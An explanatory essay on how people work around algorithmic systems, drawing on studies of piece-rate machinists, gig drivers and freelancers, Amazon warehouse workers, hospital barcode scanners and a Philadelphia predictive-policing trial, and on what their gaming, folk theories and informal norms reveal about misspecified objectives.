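# Informal workarounds and folk norms around AI systems

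## What workarounds, folk theories and informal norms are

People who use a computer system, or work under one, often depart from what its designers planned. They type false data to get past a locked screen, hold back effort so that a target will not rise, and swap theories about what the software rewards. Groups of them develop unwritten rules about such behaviour and pressure members who break them. When the software is an AI system, such as a program that assigns deliveries or a chatbot that answers questions, its owners may be able to learn from this behaviour. The system may be scoring the wrong thing or failing in places the designers never visited, or its users may simply have misunderstood it. These cases are hard to tell apart. Sociologists met the same difficulty in machine shops in the 1940s, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them and from later studies of office software.

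### Objectives and proxies

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) gathers examples from about 300 articles on organisations and their information systems. In one example, software at insurance call centres often withholds a price until the operator has filled in a set of fields about the customer. The *objective*, meaning what a system's designers or owners want it to achieve, is accurate and complete customer data. The software cannot easily check whether a date of birth is true, so it checks whether the field is full. Full fields are the *proxy*, the measurable quantity a system scores or optimises in place of the objective. Operators enter dummy data to get the price.

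The rule "no price until every field is full" is a *misspecified objective*, which is a target written into a system that differs from what its designers or the people affected want. A bug that deletes customer records would not count, because the target is right and the code fails to meet it. The term does cover a target that matches what the designers want but not what the people affected want. For example, a company may want maximum speed from its staff and measure speed accurately, while the staff want something else.

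Dummy data in required fields is a small case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people gain or lose by it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about targets in monetary policy. When nothing depends on whether the fields are full, full fields are a fair sign of careful record-keeping, because careful people fill them in. Once a price depends on them, people look for the easiest way to fill them, which is to make something up. Later formal versions of the law try to specify when this happens and how badly.

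### Names for what users do and believe

A *workaround* is a deliberate departure from the intended way of using a system, made to get past an obstacle the system creates. Mistyping a postcode is not a workaround because it isn't deliberate, and commissioning a redesign of the form is not one because it changes the intended use rather than departing from it. Alter also excludes mistakes and redesigns, but his definition is broader and covers obstacles unrelated to software, such as a manager's expectations.

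Research on workarounds begins with Leslie Gasser, a computer scientist who studied computing in routine office and engineering work in the early 1980s. *A chronology of definitions* recounts that Gasser started from "resource slip", in which the time, budget or technology available for a task is too little or of the wrong kind. People respond in one of three ways: they fit the work and the computing to each other, augment the system with their own extra labour, or work around it. By working around, Gasser meant using computing in ways its designers had not intended or avoiding it altogether. In one of Gasser's cases, which Alter repeats, engineers knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid, so they got usable results by entering the temperature coefficients as though the pipes ran cold.

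Those engineers and the insurance operators both fed false data to a computer, but only the operators were gaming. *Gaming* is a workaround that raises a measured score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. The operators' dummy entries raised the measured completeness of the records but made the records worse, while the engineers' false inputs brought the output closer to the truth. An operator who only wants to help the caller is still gaming, because the dummy entries inflate the score whatever the motive.

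A *folk theory* is an informal belief about how a system works, built from experience and talk with other users. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers of cars that steer and brake by themselves under supervision. One driver had concluded that the car would not avoid "anything that does not look like a cone". Another, after long stretches of empty road in North Dakota and Montana, thought the system needed steady input and stopped working without it. Either theory might be right, but the drivers could not check. They still acted on such beliefs, and one kept the autopilot off in crowded tourist areas because he thought it could not handle some of what it would encounter there. A statement in the owner's manual about the system's top speed is not a folk theory, even if it is wrong.

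A *ritual* is a fixed, repeated way of interacting with a system whose effect is unproven or whose value is partly symbolic. For example, a chatbot user may open every request with the same phrase, believing that it improves the answers. If the user had compared answers with and without the phrase, and kept it because the answers got better, it would be a technique instead. Symbolic rituals are easier to see outside computing. In Social Science Bites' *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (2016), the sociologist recalled a Saturday shift in a Hungarian steel mill under state socialism, when his brigade painted the slag doors green and yellow because the prime minister was coming, even though the workers thought it absurd.

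An *informal norm* is an unwritten rule about how to deal with a system, which a group shares and enforces through approval or disapproval. Enforcement distinguishes it from a common habit. If fifty operators each discover on their own that they can enter dummy data, and none of them cares what the others type, they share a workaround but not a norm. Workers in piecework factories, where one person's speed could cost everyone else money, did have norms.

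### Making out on piece rates

Donald Roy, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, spent 11 months in the mid-1940s as a machinist in a steel-processing mill. The company paid by the piece and set its rates by timing each job. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) describes what Roy saw and did there. On well-priced jobs, which the machinists called gravy, they earned up to an agreed level and then slowed down or left their machines, and some on the night shift worked less than half the shift. On badly priced jobs they also worked slowly, losing money in the hope that managers would re-time the job in their favour. They booked some jobs late to give the next shift a head start. When Roy arrived, fellow workers told him bluntly what bonus to aim for, and the group immediately pressured anyone who earned too much.

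The machinists were acting on a folk theory about management. They believed that if they showed how fast a job could be done, the company would re-time it and cut the price. Roy argued that their behaviour was mostly sensible given what they knew, whereas earlier writers had put such behaviour down to sentiment. Economists now call it the ratchet effect, and *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) notes that anecdotes about it are plentiful but proof from real workplaces is scarce. To show that someone is holding back, a researcher has to know what that person could have produced, which the worker has good reason to hide. Roy avoided this problem because he was one of the workers holding back. The 2016 paper used a controlled experiment instead.

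In present-day terms, Roy's machinists were *strategic users*, meaning people who change their present behaviour because of how they believe the system will use it later. (The driver who turns off the autopilot in a crowd is not one, since that choice concerns what the car will do now.) Holding back output is not gaming in the sense above, because it lowers the score instead of raising it, but it makes the measure just as unreliable. The company wanted to learn how long a job takes, but the times it recorded depended on how fast the machinists chose to work. *Implicit feedback* is signs of approval or dissatisfaction in what users do or say, such as rephrasing a request, as opposed to ratings they give. A company that trains a chatbot on it could have the same problem if users come to believe that their behaviour will be held against them.

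Workers did not need to understand their pay scheme to handle it. In a study of two British factories published in 1963, Tom Lupton found workers who delayed handing in finished work and kept it in a "kitty", so that good weeks could cover bad ones. They could not have explained the scheme's formula. Lupton wrote of such customs that "it is enough to know that it does" work. The customs were close to ritual, except that they lasted only while they gave good results. Lupton also recorded that the group called a person who worked too fast and endangered everyone's rates a "job-spoiler".

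About thirty years after Roy, Burawoy took a job in the same machine shop, but this time management and the other workers knew about the research. Industrial sociologists had always asked why workers restrict output. Burawoy told Social Science Bites that the puzzle he saw on the shop floor was why people worked extraordinarily hard when the company guaranteed a minimum wage however little they produced.

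In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Burawoy argued that the machinists were playing a game. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026) describes how it worked. Incentive pay began above 100 percent of the standard rate, and "making out" meant reaching one's own target above that line. Some machinists were content with 125 percent, while others were in a foul mood below 140, the ceiling that everyone recognised. Foremen helped people make out. Workers disciplined those who went over the ceiling and competed for the easier jobs and machines. Money mattered less than one might expect. Roy had already noticed that machinists talked about their earnings as if they were game scores.

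Burawoy argued that the game served both sides. Workers got relief from boredom, some control over the day and standing among their peers. The employer got far more effort than the guaranteed wage would have bought, and a workforce that took the piece-rate system for granted, since people trying to win a game seldom dispute its rules. This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from workarounds. A trick that users enjoy and managers quietly assist can keep a bad target in place for decades, because neither side has a reason to complain.

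This reading rests on one shop, and the workers there rejected part of it. When Burawoy asked them why they worked so hard, they were furious, because they did not think they did. Burawoy's later job in a Hungarian machine shop also raises doubts about the reading. The machines were similar and pay was again by the piece, but there was no guaranteed minimum, and people worked even harder. Insecurity alone seems able to produce at least as much effort as a game. Minotakis adds that Burawoy described the protected American factory just as its protections were about to weaken.

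The machinists also knew the rules of their game, and Minotakis takes this to be the main difference from work today. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, who often have to guess what the software counts. A newsroom dashboard that shows how many people read each article is not algorithmic management unless someone uses it to rate the writers. Delivery riders who try to work out which refusals will lead to fewer orders are still playing Burawoy's kind of game, but they need folk theories to play it at all. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, apply Burawoy's idea to Amazon warehouses, where workers call their own moves "tricks".

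### Everyday resistance

James Scott, an American political scientist, studied similar behaviour as a form of conflict. His *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes a rice-growing village in Malaysia where combine harvesters had taken paid work away from the poor. Open protest was dangerous, so the poor mostly avoided it. Instead they worked slowly, stole small amounts of grain, pretended not to understand and only appeared to comply. Scott called this everyday resistance. It needs little planning or leadership, each act is small enough to deny, and it avoids direct confrontation. Critics question whether a hungry man who takes a sack of rice is resisting or only feeding himself. Scott thought the question was badly framed because, for the poor, the same act usually serves both purposes.

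Scott could see a machinist's slowness as a refusal he is afraid to make openly, while Burawoy could see it as a move in a game that binds him to the factory. I doubt that any general theory settles this, and production records cannot, because they show only the slowness. Alter's survey lists resistance as one of nine ways researchers have viewed workarounds, alongside "creative acts", "hazards" and "facades of compliance". Scott's account is still useful to designers, because it implies that when people expect to be punished for complaining, a lack of complaints about a system is poor evidence that it works.

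### Four reasons for a workaround

People may use a workaround to repair a system that fails in their particular setting. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a first-hand account from a university where staff were meant to use Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to ask questions about a spending log. The log was heading for more than 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. One of the researchers, who worked on the project, wrote a short program to condense the log into summaries that Copilot could handle. This is one person's account of their own fix, and it gives only one side of the office politics. But the technical part is clear enough, and it shows that a repair need not point to a misspecified objective, since everyone agreed on what the tool was for and the problem was its limited capacity.

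Others act to protect themselves from the system. Roy's machinists on gravy jobs are the classic example. Their workaround revealed little about how to make parts but a good deal about how far they trusted management not to cut rates.

A third group of workarounds benefits the people who use them at someone else's expense. Alter mentions a field technician who makes a mistake and records it as "customer error". The system's owners learn that the error codes are easy to fake, which is useful, but it would be odd to conclude that they should share the technician's goals.

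Some workarounds rest on a mistaken belief. Suppose a machinist holds back output so that management won't re-time the job, but management in his shop never re-times jobs. He loses pay every week for no benefit. The target may be sound, and management may instead need to explain it better or build trust with workers.

A real workaround can fit more than one category. Alter cites a hospital study of the barcode scanners that check whether the right patient is getting the right drug. It found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, among them smudged labels, failing batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed. Staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs and carts and scanned those. That is a repair, since the patient needs the drug and the wristband will not scan. It is also gaming by the definition above, because a scan of a doorjamb counts as a check on the patient. In five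 nursing homes, staff got past a block on excessive doses by entering the same drug several times. This repaired a crude rule if the prescribed dose was right, but the same keystrokes would defeat the safeguard if staff were mistaken about the dose.

Keystrokes do not reveal a user's reasons, so what researchers can learn about them depends on what other evidence they have. Ethnographers and other field researchers, who spend months beside drivers, warehouse workers, police officers or court staff, can find out what people do and what they are trying to achieve, but seldom how common it is. Interviews and forum posts show what users believe but are weak evidence of whether the beliefs are true. An experiment can test whether a belief changes behaviour, or whether a trick works, usually in a simpler setting than the one where it arose. Surveys count the people willing to admit to a practice,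 and case reports show how one workaround went wrong in one office. A formal model can work out when gaming a system benefits users and who is worse off as a result, and price data can show whether people in a real market behave as the model predicts. Only tests that train a system on what users do and say can show whether it improves by learning from them or just picks up their tricks and mistakes.

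## Ethnographies of drivers, freelancers and warehouse workers

In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman compare two companies that supervise workers through software and customer ratings instead of a manager. Cameron drove for the first, a ride-hailing company they call RideHail, in a large American city between 2016 and 2019. Rahman used the second, a freelancing website they call FindWork, from 2015 to 2019, both as a freelancer looking for projects and as a customer hiring people for them. They report 189 interviews, although their counts for the two platforms, 107 and 77, add up to 184. FindWork also gave them 200 randomly chosen records of messages between freelancers and customers. These are valuable because they show what people did at the time, not just what they later chose to tell an interviewer.

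### Matching and rating

RideHail's software assigned each ride according to the driver's distance from the passenger, rating, record of accepting and cancelling rides, and type of car. Drivers could not see this process. They could decline or cancel a ride, but doing either lowered a score that affected later assignments. On FindWork, customers chose the freelancer, and the software ranked freelancers in search results and suggested candidates.

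Both companies used customers' star ratings as a proxy for good service. A RideHail driver's rating was the average over the last 500 rides. FindWork's customers scored freelancers on six criteria, including deadlines and quality, and the software averaged these scores into one number per project. Nobody held customers accountable for their scores, and workers on both platforms thought the ratings reflected a customer's mood as much as the quality of the work.

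A one-star rating lowers a new driver's average far more than a veteran's. It takes a driver with 500 five-star ratings down to 4.99, but one with only nine down to 4.6. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*, a summary of research by the accounting scholar Emma McDaid, puts Uber's minimum average rating at around 4.5 to 4.6.

### Before, during and after a task

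Workers had the most freedom before a task began, because the customer could not yet rate them and knew little about what they were doing. RideHail drivers phoned passengers, ostensibly to confirm a name or pickup point, but actually to find out the destination, which the app hid, and to judge the passenger's temper. One driver cancelled on a passenger whose message mentioned being in a rush, reasoning that the passenger would resent a driver who stopped at a yellow light.

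Cancelling a ride counted against the driver, so drivers talked passengers into cancelling instead. At airports, this let drivers keep their place at the front of the queue until they got a ride they liked, while the passenger could have to pay a fee. On FindWork, one freelancer refused to start without a promise of a five-star rating, and another offered a low price in return for a perfect rating.

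Once work started, the customer was watching, so most tactics needed the customer's help or inattention. A freelancer building a computer game waited until the customer was pleased, then suggested closing the contract, exchanging ratings and opening a new contract for the rest of the job. The customer agreed. FindWork counted each contract as a new project, so a satisfied customer could outweigh a dissatisfied one by rating the same job several times. For example, if profiles showed a simple average, a freelancer with one three-star project and one five-star project would have a rating of 4.0. Splitting the five-star project into four contracts, each rated five stars, would raise it to 4.6.

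Another freelancer had worked for more than 20 hours on an Android app without finishing it, and the customer threatened a bad rating. After they negotiated, the freelancer refunded eight hours' pay, and the customer offered good feedback in exchange for the partial source code. The freelancer sent the code only after the five-star rating appeared, so the profile showed a perfect score for a project that had failed.

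Workers on both platforms also ended jobs early and gave up some or all of the pay, because customers could not rate a cancelled task. A driver who did this just short of the destination lost part of the fare and drove the last stretch without the company's insurance.

After the task, only the company could remove a bad score. RideHail drivers who expected a low rating gave the passenger one first. They believed that the company acted on a low rating only when the two sides disagreed, so two low scores would cancel out. Cameron and Rahman had no company data to test this folk theory. Whether or not the theory is true, the practice distorts drivers' ratings of passengers, which RideHail collected to learn about bad behaviour by passengers. Workers could also file a dispute, though few expected to win. One driver got a passenger's refund reversed by sending in dashboard-camera footage.

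Cameron and Rahman conclude that workers have less room to resist at each stage, as customers gain the power to watch and then to rate them. Their explanation is persuasive, but they did not count how often each tactic worked, and the freelancer with the source code still had leverage late in the job. The early tactics also depend on the companies not monitoring conversations. After the fieldwork ended, FindWork began reminding people who exchanged contact details before a project that they could not move the conversation off the platform, though it did not punish those who did.

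Most of these tactics are gaming, but they still point to a real fault in the ratings. Drivers who use a phone call to screen out angry passengers avoid some ratings that would have had nothing to do with their driving. But they can also use the same call to screen out people who live somewhere inconvenient, and RideHail can't tell from the average rating which they did.

### Faking a location

A company that dispatches drivers wants whoever can arrive soonest, but its software measures the position of a phone. *Amazon drivers are hanging smartphones in trees to get more work* (2020), a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes phones hung near Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops in the Chicago suburbs. According to people familiar with the matter, contract drivers synced their own phones with the ones in the tree and waited nearby for orders. Oddity Central, repeating Bloomberg's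 account, said this might work because Amazon's system could place a phone to within about 20 feet in a city with good coverage, so a phone by the shop door would get an offer before a driver parked a block away.

The measured distance fell although the drivers had not moved, and any extra orders they got would otherwise have gone to other drivers. Roberts (2020), in *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees*, presented the phones as a desperate measure by people trying to earn a few dollars. But *Amazon Delivery Drivers Hacking Scheduling System*, on Schneier on Security, quotes a passage in which drivers who had watched the scheme believed that an unknown middleman was charging drivers for access to routes. A wireless-industry specialist thought people hung several phones to spread the orders over several accounts and avoid detection.

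An Amazon spokesperson disputed the story, saying that waiting in the car park or using the shop's wifi was not an effective way to get more instant offers. Yet Inverse's *Amazon wasted no time in squashing delivery drivers' hack* relayed a later Bloomberg report that drivers who had used the phones were getting less work and people further away were getting more. If so, distance had affected who got offers, and Amazon had reduced that effect. All this comes from journalists' interviews and drivers' impressions of their own orders, which are good evidence that people hung the phones but weaker evidence that doing so got them more work.

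Some drivers instead try to look available without receiving requests. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2015), whom Cameron and Rahman cite, described ride-hailing drivers who qualified for a guaranteed hourly wage by parking where the software could detect them but a request was unlikely. The company wanted cars ready for passengers, but these drivers could earn the wage while avoiding requests.

*Gamification and work games* (Vasudevan and Chan, 2022) describes a related trick found on UberPeople.net, a large drivers' forum. In 2018 Uber began testing surge pay as a flat dollar bonus instead of a multiple of the normal rate. Drivers entered a busy area to secure the bonus, left for a neighbouring town and collected it on an ordinary trip there. They called this Mario Karting, after the video game in which players pick up power-ups. Uber offers surge pay to bring drivers to waiting passengers,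 but the trick let drivers collect it without picking up anyone in the busy area. Uber could instead pay the bonus only for trips that start in the busy area, but then a driver who went there and found no passenger would get no bonus.

### What drivers know about their cities

Drivers often know what the app's map gets wrong. A doctoral researcher writing in The Conversation interviewed 25 drivers in Lagos over six months, took 40 ride-hailing trips and held three group discussions. Lagos has no proper address system, and the Uber and Bolt apps could send drivers into traffic jams, bad roads and construction sites. The delays led to quarrels with passengers, cancellations and lower ratings, even when the driver had followed the app's directions exactly.

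Lagos drivers responded by asking passengers to cancel and then driving them anyway, by a better route and at a lower price. They could justify this by pointing to the faulty maps, and they also wanted to avoid the commission. WeeTracker's *Nigeria's E-Hailing Drivers Are Taking 'Offline Trips' To Dodge Fees* (2026) reports one driver's figures for a 38-kilometre trip. The fare was about 11,000 naira, and about 8,500 was left after Bolt's 25 percent commission. The driver spent 6,600 on fuel, leaving 1,900 naira, or about $1.39, for more than an hour's driving.

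The commission on that trip was larger than the driver's profit. If the driver and passenger had agreed on the same fare in cash outside the app, the profit would have more than doubled. They could have taken 1,000 naira off the price and both been better off. But they would have lost the app's record of the journey, in a city where drivers say passengers have killed some of their colleagues.

*Algorithmic control and resistance in the gig economy* (Lata, 2025) describes the same practice in Dhaka, where drivers call it *khep*. Lata interviewed 27 drivers in 2023 and held a discussion with ten members of an unregistered drivers' union. Drivers asked the passenger to cancel, charged less than the app's price and exchanged phone numbers for future rides. Uber took 25 percent of the fare, and some drivers of rented cars gave half their income to the owner. Lata presents *khep* as new to research,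 but apart from the name it is almost the same as the Lagos offline trip. Lata recruited 25 of the 27 drivers through rides on the apps, so the study would have missed drivers who had left the apps.

Uber passengers in Dhaka complained that drivers accepted rides and then cancelled them. Drivers replied that they could not see the destination or the payment method before accepting. Uber changed the app to show both, and Lata writes that this solved the problem. Yet drivers were still describing *khep* in 2023. Giving drivers more information could reduce cancellations because neither side gained from wasted trips, but it would not settle *khep*, which is a dispute over who keeps the commission.

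Refusals in Dhaka are harder to classify. Drivers avoided some areas, including parts of the old city, because the lanes were too narrow for a car or the traffic was too heavy. Some also turned down trips that were too short to be worth the congestion. Uber blocked a driver's app for a couple of hours after three refusals, whether the car would not fit down the lane or the driver was holding out for a better fare.

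Drivers can also use their knowledge of the roads to benefit only themselves. In the threads that Vasudevan and Chan read, drivers compared Uber's route with their own knowledge and other navigation apps to find a longer route that took no more time. Uber paid them by distance, while the passenger's price was already fixed. The drivers called this longhauling and said it cost passengers nothing. But one driver first asked passengers how long they had lived in the city, and took the longer route with tourists and newcomers. Choosing passengers who were less likely to notice the detour casts doubt on the claim that it was harmless.

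### Tricks in Amazon warehouses

Cheon and Erickson studied a workplace with both tracking software and human managers. Over two years, EunJeong Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. She had no direct access to the warehouses, so the study relies on workers' own descriptions of their tricks.

In Amazon's warehouses, items, shelves, containers and staff badges all carry barcodes, and software rates workers largely by the time between scans. "Pickers" fetch goods from the shelves, "stowers" put them there, and both must meet an hourly rate. Workers online said the standard was 200 items an hour for a new picker and 420 in the busiest seasons. A gap of more than a few minutes counts as time off task, which the worker has to explain. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant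 dismissal. Amazon also uses the scans to track its stock, so a false scan can distort both the measure of speed and the inventory.

A picker who gets a badly spread-out route can log out of the scanner and wait five minutes. The software registers that nobody is working on those orders and gives the route to a colleague, who then has to do the walking. The picker logs back in and receives another route, probably a better one. The trick is attractive because the hourly target doesn't account for route length. The worker who described it also complained that Amazon's rates ignore how much harder some items are to handle than others.

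"Virtual picking" bypasses the software's scanning sequence, in which the picker scans a container, then the item's location, then the item. One worker used the laptop and printer on her cart to print the location and item barcodes, then scanned them while standing in one place. She said that pickers who follow the computer's instructions keep making the same trips back and forth, so the workaround may cut some unnecessary walking. But scanning printed copies removes the evidence that someone went to the shelf and found the item. That matters to a company whose "biggest issue", according to another interviewee, is a mismatch between its stock and its online shop.

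Real and apparent savings are easier to tell apart in the case of ten identical books. The stower is supposed to scan a book, shelve it, scan the shelf and repeat this for each copy. One interviewee instead picked up one copy, scanned it and the shelf ten times in a row, and then shelved all ten in one pile. This lowered his average time to scan and stow an item.

Cheon and Erickson give no timings for this, so the figures below are invented. They are based on assumed times of two seconds for any scan, four seconds to shelve one book and 15 seconds to shelve a pile of ten.

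| Ten identical books (invented figures) | Prescribed order | One pile at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning, 20 scans | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Shelving | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Actual time | 80 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time from first scan to last | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Actual time per book | 8 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Recorded time per book | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |

The stower's recorded time fell by 40 seconds, but he really saved only 25, because shelving one pile is quicker than shelving ten books separately. The other 15 seconds go unrecorded because he spends them shelving the pile after the last scan, when the software has already counted the books as stowed.

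Those 15 seconds stay hidden if Amazon's software ignores short gaps between items, because the average time per item is then too low. If the software adds each gap to the next item's time, the average is correct over a whole shift. A count of books per hour is harder to distort. At the recorded four seconds a book, the stower would seem to shelve 900 an hour, but the true figure would be about 655, still well above the 450 of the prescribed order. A manager who set targets from the recorded time would be demanding a pace that stowers could not reach even with the trick.

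Amazon could keep the real 25 seconds by letting stowers scan once and enter a quantity. It would then have to accept that a stower who miscounts the pile leaves the inventory wrong, a risk the trick already creates.

Workers use other tricks to get short breaks. A stower who wants to step away asks a friend at a nearby station to stow one item on the stower's scanner after two or three minutes. This takes the friend about 30 seconds and keeps the gap between scans below the limit. Amazon tracks these gaps to catch idleness, but here the record depends on whether the worker has a friend nearby. Pickers had a simpler method. When they went to the toilet, they opened a menu on the screen, which stopped the clock that measured time since the last scan. A company that learned of this could remove the loophole, or it could review whether the limit is set correctly, given that people evade it to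 use the toilet.

### Consent, resistance and edited data

Cheon and Erickson sort the tricks by how far workers accept the system's aim. In *active consenting-resistance*, workers pursue a high rate and exploit weaknesses in the software to reach it, as in virtual picking. In *passive consenting-resistance*, they keep up the rate but break a rule out of managers' sight, for example by sitting down on a case of water. In *non-consenting resistance*, they reject the aim, for example by clocking in with a fake GPS location or hiding in the toilets. Most of the tricks were active and consenting, so Cheon and Erickson think Amazon is unlikely to act against them, though the hidden seconds and unreliable scans give it some reason to.

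"Consent" may be too strong a word here. Burawoy's machinists kept their guaranteed wage even if they lost the game. Amazon workers can lose their jobs over a low rate, and one said his manager treated 99.6 percent of the target as underperformance unless he had an excuse. Cheon and Erickson count workers as consenting because they can choose not to use the tricks, but workers have much less choice about the rate that makes the tricks worthwhile.

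Managers changed the data too. When a conveyor stopped or a scanner logged someone out, a manager could clear the resulting gap, which made the record more accurate. Whether they did so depended partly on personal relations. The software once recorded an hour of one interviewee's work as a break. The interviewee attributed the easy correction to getting on well with management.

Another interviewee said that managers edited people's time to hide hours that would have lowered the managers' own figure, the number of items handled per hour of labour. For example, if a warehouse handled 10,000 items in 100 hours, removing ten hours from the record would raise the figure from 100 items an hour to 111. No managers took part in the study, so this account comes only from workers, although some of them had helped managers with the numbers. If they are right, a warehouse's own log is a poor guide to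 how long tasks take, because both workers and managers have adjusted it.

### How tricks spread and who objects to them

Warehouse workers learned about the system mainly online. They rarely traded tips in person because their stations are isolated and the pace leaves little time to talk. Drivers are even more scattered. Cameron tried to recruit interviewees by asking drivers to introduce other drivers, but this hardly worked because most did not know any. Drivers use forums, Facebook groups and messaging apps instead, although UNSW BusinessThink reports that McDaid also went to early-morning coffee meetings that Uber drivers organised. Some tricks, such as mass log-offs to trigger surge fares, need many drivers to act at once.

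Two forum studies show how researchers' choice of what to read affects what they can find. Allen-Robertson (2017), in *The Uber Game*, used text-analysis software to find the main topics in 9,355 threads on a major international forum for Uber drivers. *The Uber Game* argues that drivers work out the app's hidden rules much as players work out the rules of a game. The software can map what drivers talk about, but frequent discussion of a trick may mean that it is popular, has stopped working, or makes people angry. Vasudevan and Chan closely read only 157 threads, choosing ones with at least 50 comments. This selection favours tricks that drivers argue over and could miss those that everyone uses and nobody disputes.

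Companies can also read the public forums where workers share tricks. This may be one reason the tricks keep changing, along with the companies' own updates. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* describes Uber drivers as repeatedly reassessing their situation, exploring their options and then acting.

"Shuffling" was among the tricks that drivers debated most fiercely on UberPeople.net. Some drivers stopped close to the pickup point, avoided the passenger for five minutes and then collected the $5 no-show fee. Critics in the threads that Vasudevan and Chan studied said this was unfair to honest drivers and put everyone at risk of discipline. Defenders replied that it made up for Uber's unfair pay. The critics were trying to establish an informal norm, but strangers on a forum have few ways to enforce one beyond disapproval.

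Drivers' groups in Lagos had more power. Members of the online groups told each other whether an offline fare was reasonable and shared passengers' details for safety. An article in The Conversation reports an informant's story about a passenger who refused to pay. After the driver posted about it in a WhatsApp group, about 27 drivers went to see her, seized her iPhone and collected the fare plus money for damages. The story is second-hand but plausible, since on offline trips there is no company to make passengers pay or to hear their complaints. In Dhaka, members of the drivers' union shared their live locations on Telegram and posted coded messages when they felt in danger. They told Lata that this had twice helped to rescue a driver and car from hijackers.

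Cheon and Erickson report no norm against logging out to shed a bad route, although doing so makes a colleague's day worse. One likely reason is that the colleague cannot tell who shed it. In Roy's machine shop, by contrast, everyone could see who was working too fast. Stowing an item for an absent friend comes closer to a norm, but the interviewee described it as something friends do for each other and mentioned no penalty for refusing. Rival drivers could see the phones hung in trees, and Oddity Central mentions an internal email showing that drivers had reported the practice to Amazon.

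### What fieldwork leaves uncounted

Fieldwork can also reveal what a score means to the people who receive it. UNSW BusinessThink's *How workers create meaning in the gig economy* describes Cameron's research on ride-hailing drivers, many of whom checked the app constantly, even outside work, and felt good when they did. Others wanted only to get passengers from one place to another and refused to stop at McDonald's for pay that one driver put at 17 cents a minute. A driver from each group could have the same average rating but respond quite differently to a change in how the company calculates it.

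None of these studies can be used to estimate how common a trick is. Of the FindWork freelancers and customers whom Rahman interviewed, 84 percent had been registered for at least a year, so people who failed quickly and left hardly appear. Cheon found her 16 interviewees in communities where workers discuss tricks, which probably makes tricks look more widespread than they are. But many people she approached refused to talk, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or suspected her of working for Amazon, and the heaviest users of tricks had the most reason to refuse.

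The overall harm or benefit is just as uncertain. Cameron and Rahman list several harms to the platforms, including repeated matching, lost commission, missing ratings and time spent on disputes. They had no company figures for these or for possible gains, such as drivers staying longer because they can avoid abusive passengers. To settle even the ten-books case, a researcher would need data that only Amazon can collect: hourly totals for stowers who use the trick and those who don't, and a physical count of the shelves they filled.

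## Field studies of police officers and court staff

Police officers and judges mostly deal with software that advises them, and many ignore it. Place-based crime prediction is the best-studied example. The software uses a police department's past crime records to estimate how many crimes to expect in each small square of the city during the next shift, and the department sends patrols to the squares with the highest estimates. The goal is to prevent crime, and the proxy is recorded crime, which depends partly on what officers notice and write down.

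### The Philadelphia experiment

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that ran from June 2015 to January 2016. The researchers assigned 20 of the city's 22 police districts to four conditions, five districts to each. Control districts patrolled as usual. In "awareness" districts, officers heard at roll call which squares the software had picked and went there when they had time. The other ten districts did the same but also dedicated a car to the squares, marked in five districts and unmarked in five. The first three months covered property crime on the day shift. The researchers then randomly reassigned the districts, and another three months covered violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m.

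A program called HunchLab picked three squares per district for each eight-hour shift, each 500 feet on a side, or little more than a city block. The researchers constrained the program in two ways that made it less accurate. It had to name three squares in every district, even the quiet ones, and it shuffled its top choices slightly so that the same squares would not come up every day. HunchLab's developers had added the shuffle because officers in another city complained that returning to the same place was boring.

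Researchers rode along on 101 shifts in the dedicated cars and noted every 15 minutes what the officers were doing. During about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift, at least half of the observed cars were working in or next to their squares, and during the rest of the shift fewer than half were. Officers may have spent even less time there when no researcher was riding along, but nobody could check because the city's police cars had no automatic locators.

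Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher analyse the notes from these rides in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*. Two officers on the evening shift said a homicide had happened a block outside their square, but the square had not moved in the days since. They expected it to move because one shooting often leads to a retaliatory shooting nearby, a pattern criminologists have also found. They also complained that roughly the same two squares had come up three nights in a row without any violent crime, though the researchers did not check this against the software's output. Another officer said the software had dropped a square shortly before a homicide there.

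Some of these complaints may have more to do with the experiment than with crime prediction. The two officers thought their third square, in a quiet corner of the district, made no sense, but it may have been on the map only because the experiment required three. The square that disappeared before a homicide may have dropped out in the shuffle. Officers could see the misses but couldn't find out what caused them.

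Near misses are also to be expected from forecasts on this scale. In the control districts, 176 violent crimes happened during the experiment's hours, and 24 of them were in the three squares or the squares touching them. Those areas covered about 5 percent of a district, so the software did more than twice as well as chance but still missed 86 percent of the crimes. The 24 crimes were spread over five districts and 92 nights, which is one for every 19 shifts. An officer could patrol the squares for weeks and see nothing, while hearing on the radio about trouble elsewhere.

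The radio calls caused the most anger. The department got no extra cars for the experiment, and officers in the dedicated cars were not supposed to take ordinary calls outside their squares. One of them, with ten jobs waiting, asked a researcher sarcastically whether he was really going to patrol the grid. Officers have an informal norm that everyone takes a fair share of the calls and comes quickly when a colleague is in danger. The rules allowed officers in the squares to back up a colleague who asked for help, but many did not understand this at first.

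This complaint is better evidence of a misspecified objective than the missed homicides are. If a department wants both crime prevention and fast responses, maximising a car's time in three squares is a poor target, and better forecasts would not fix that.

Some officers found the squares useful. One, who had worked in her district for years, was surprised by how many streets she had never patrolled until the software sent her there. Others said quiet squares gave them time to talk to residents, who told them about recent crimes.

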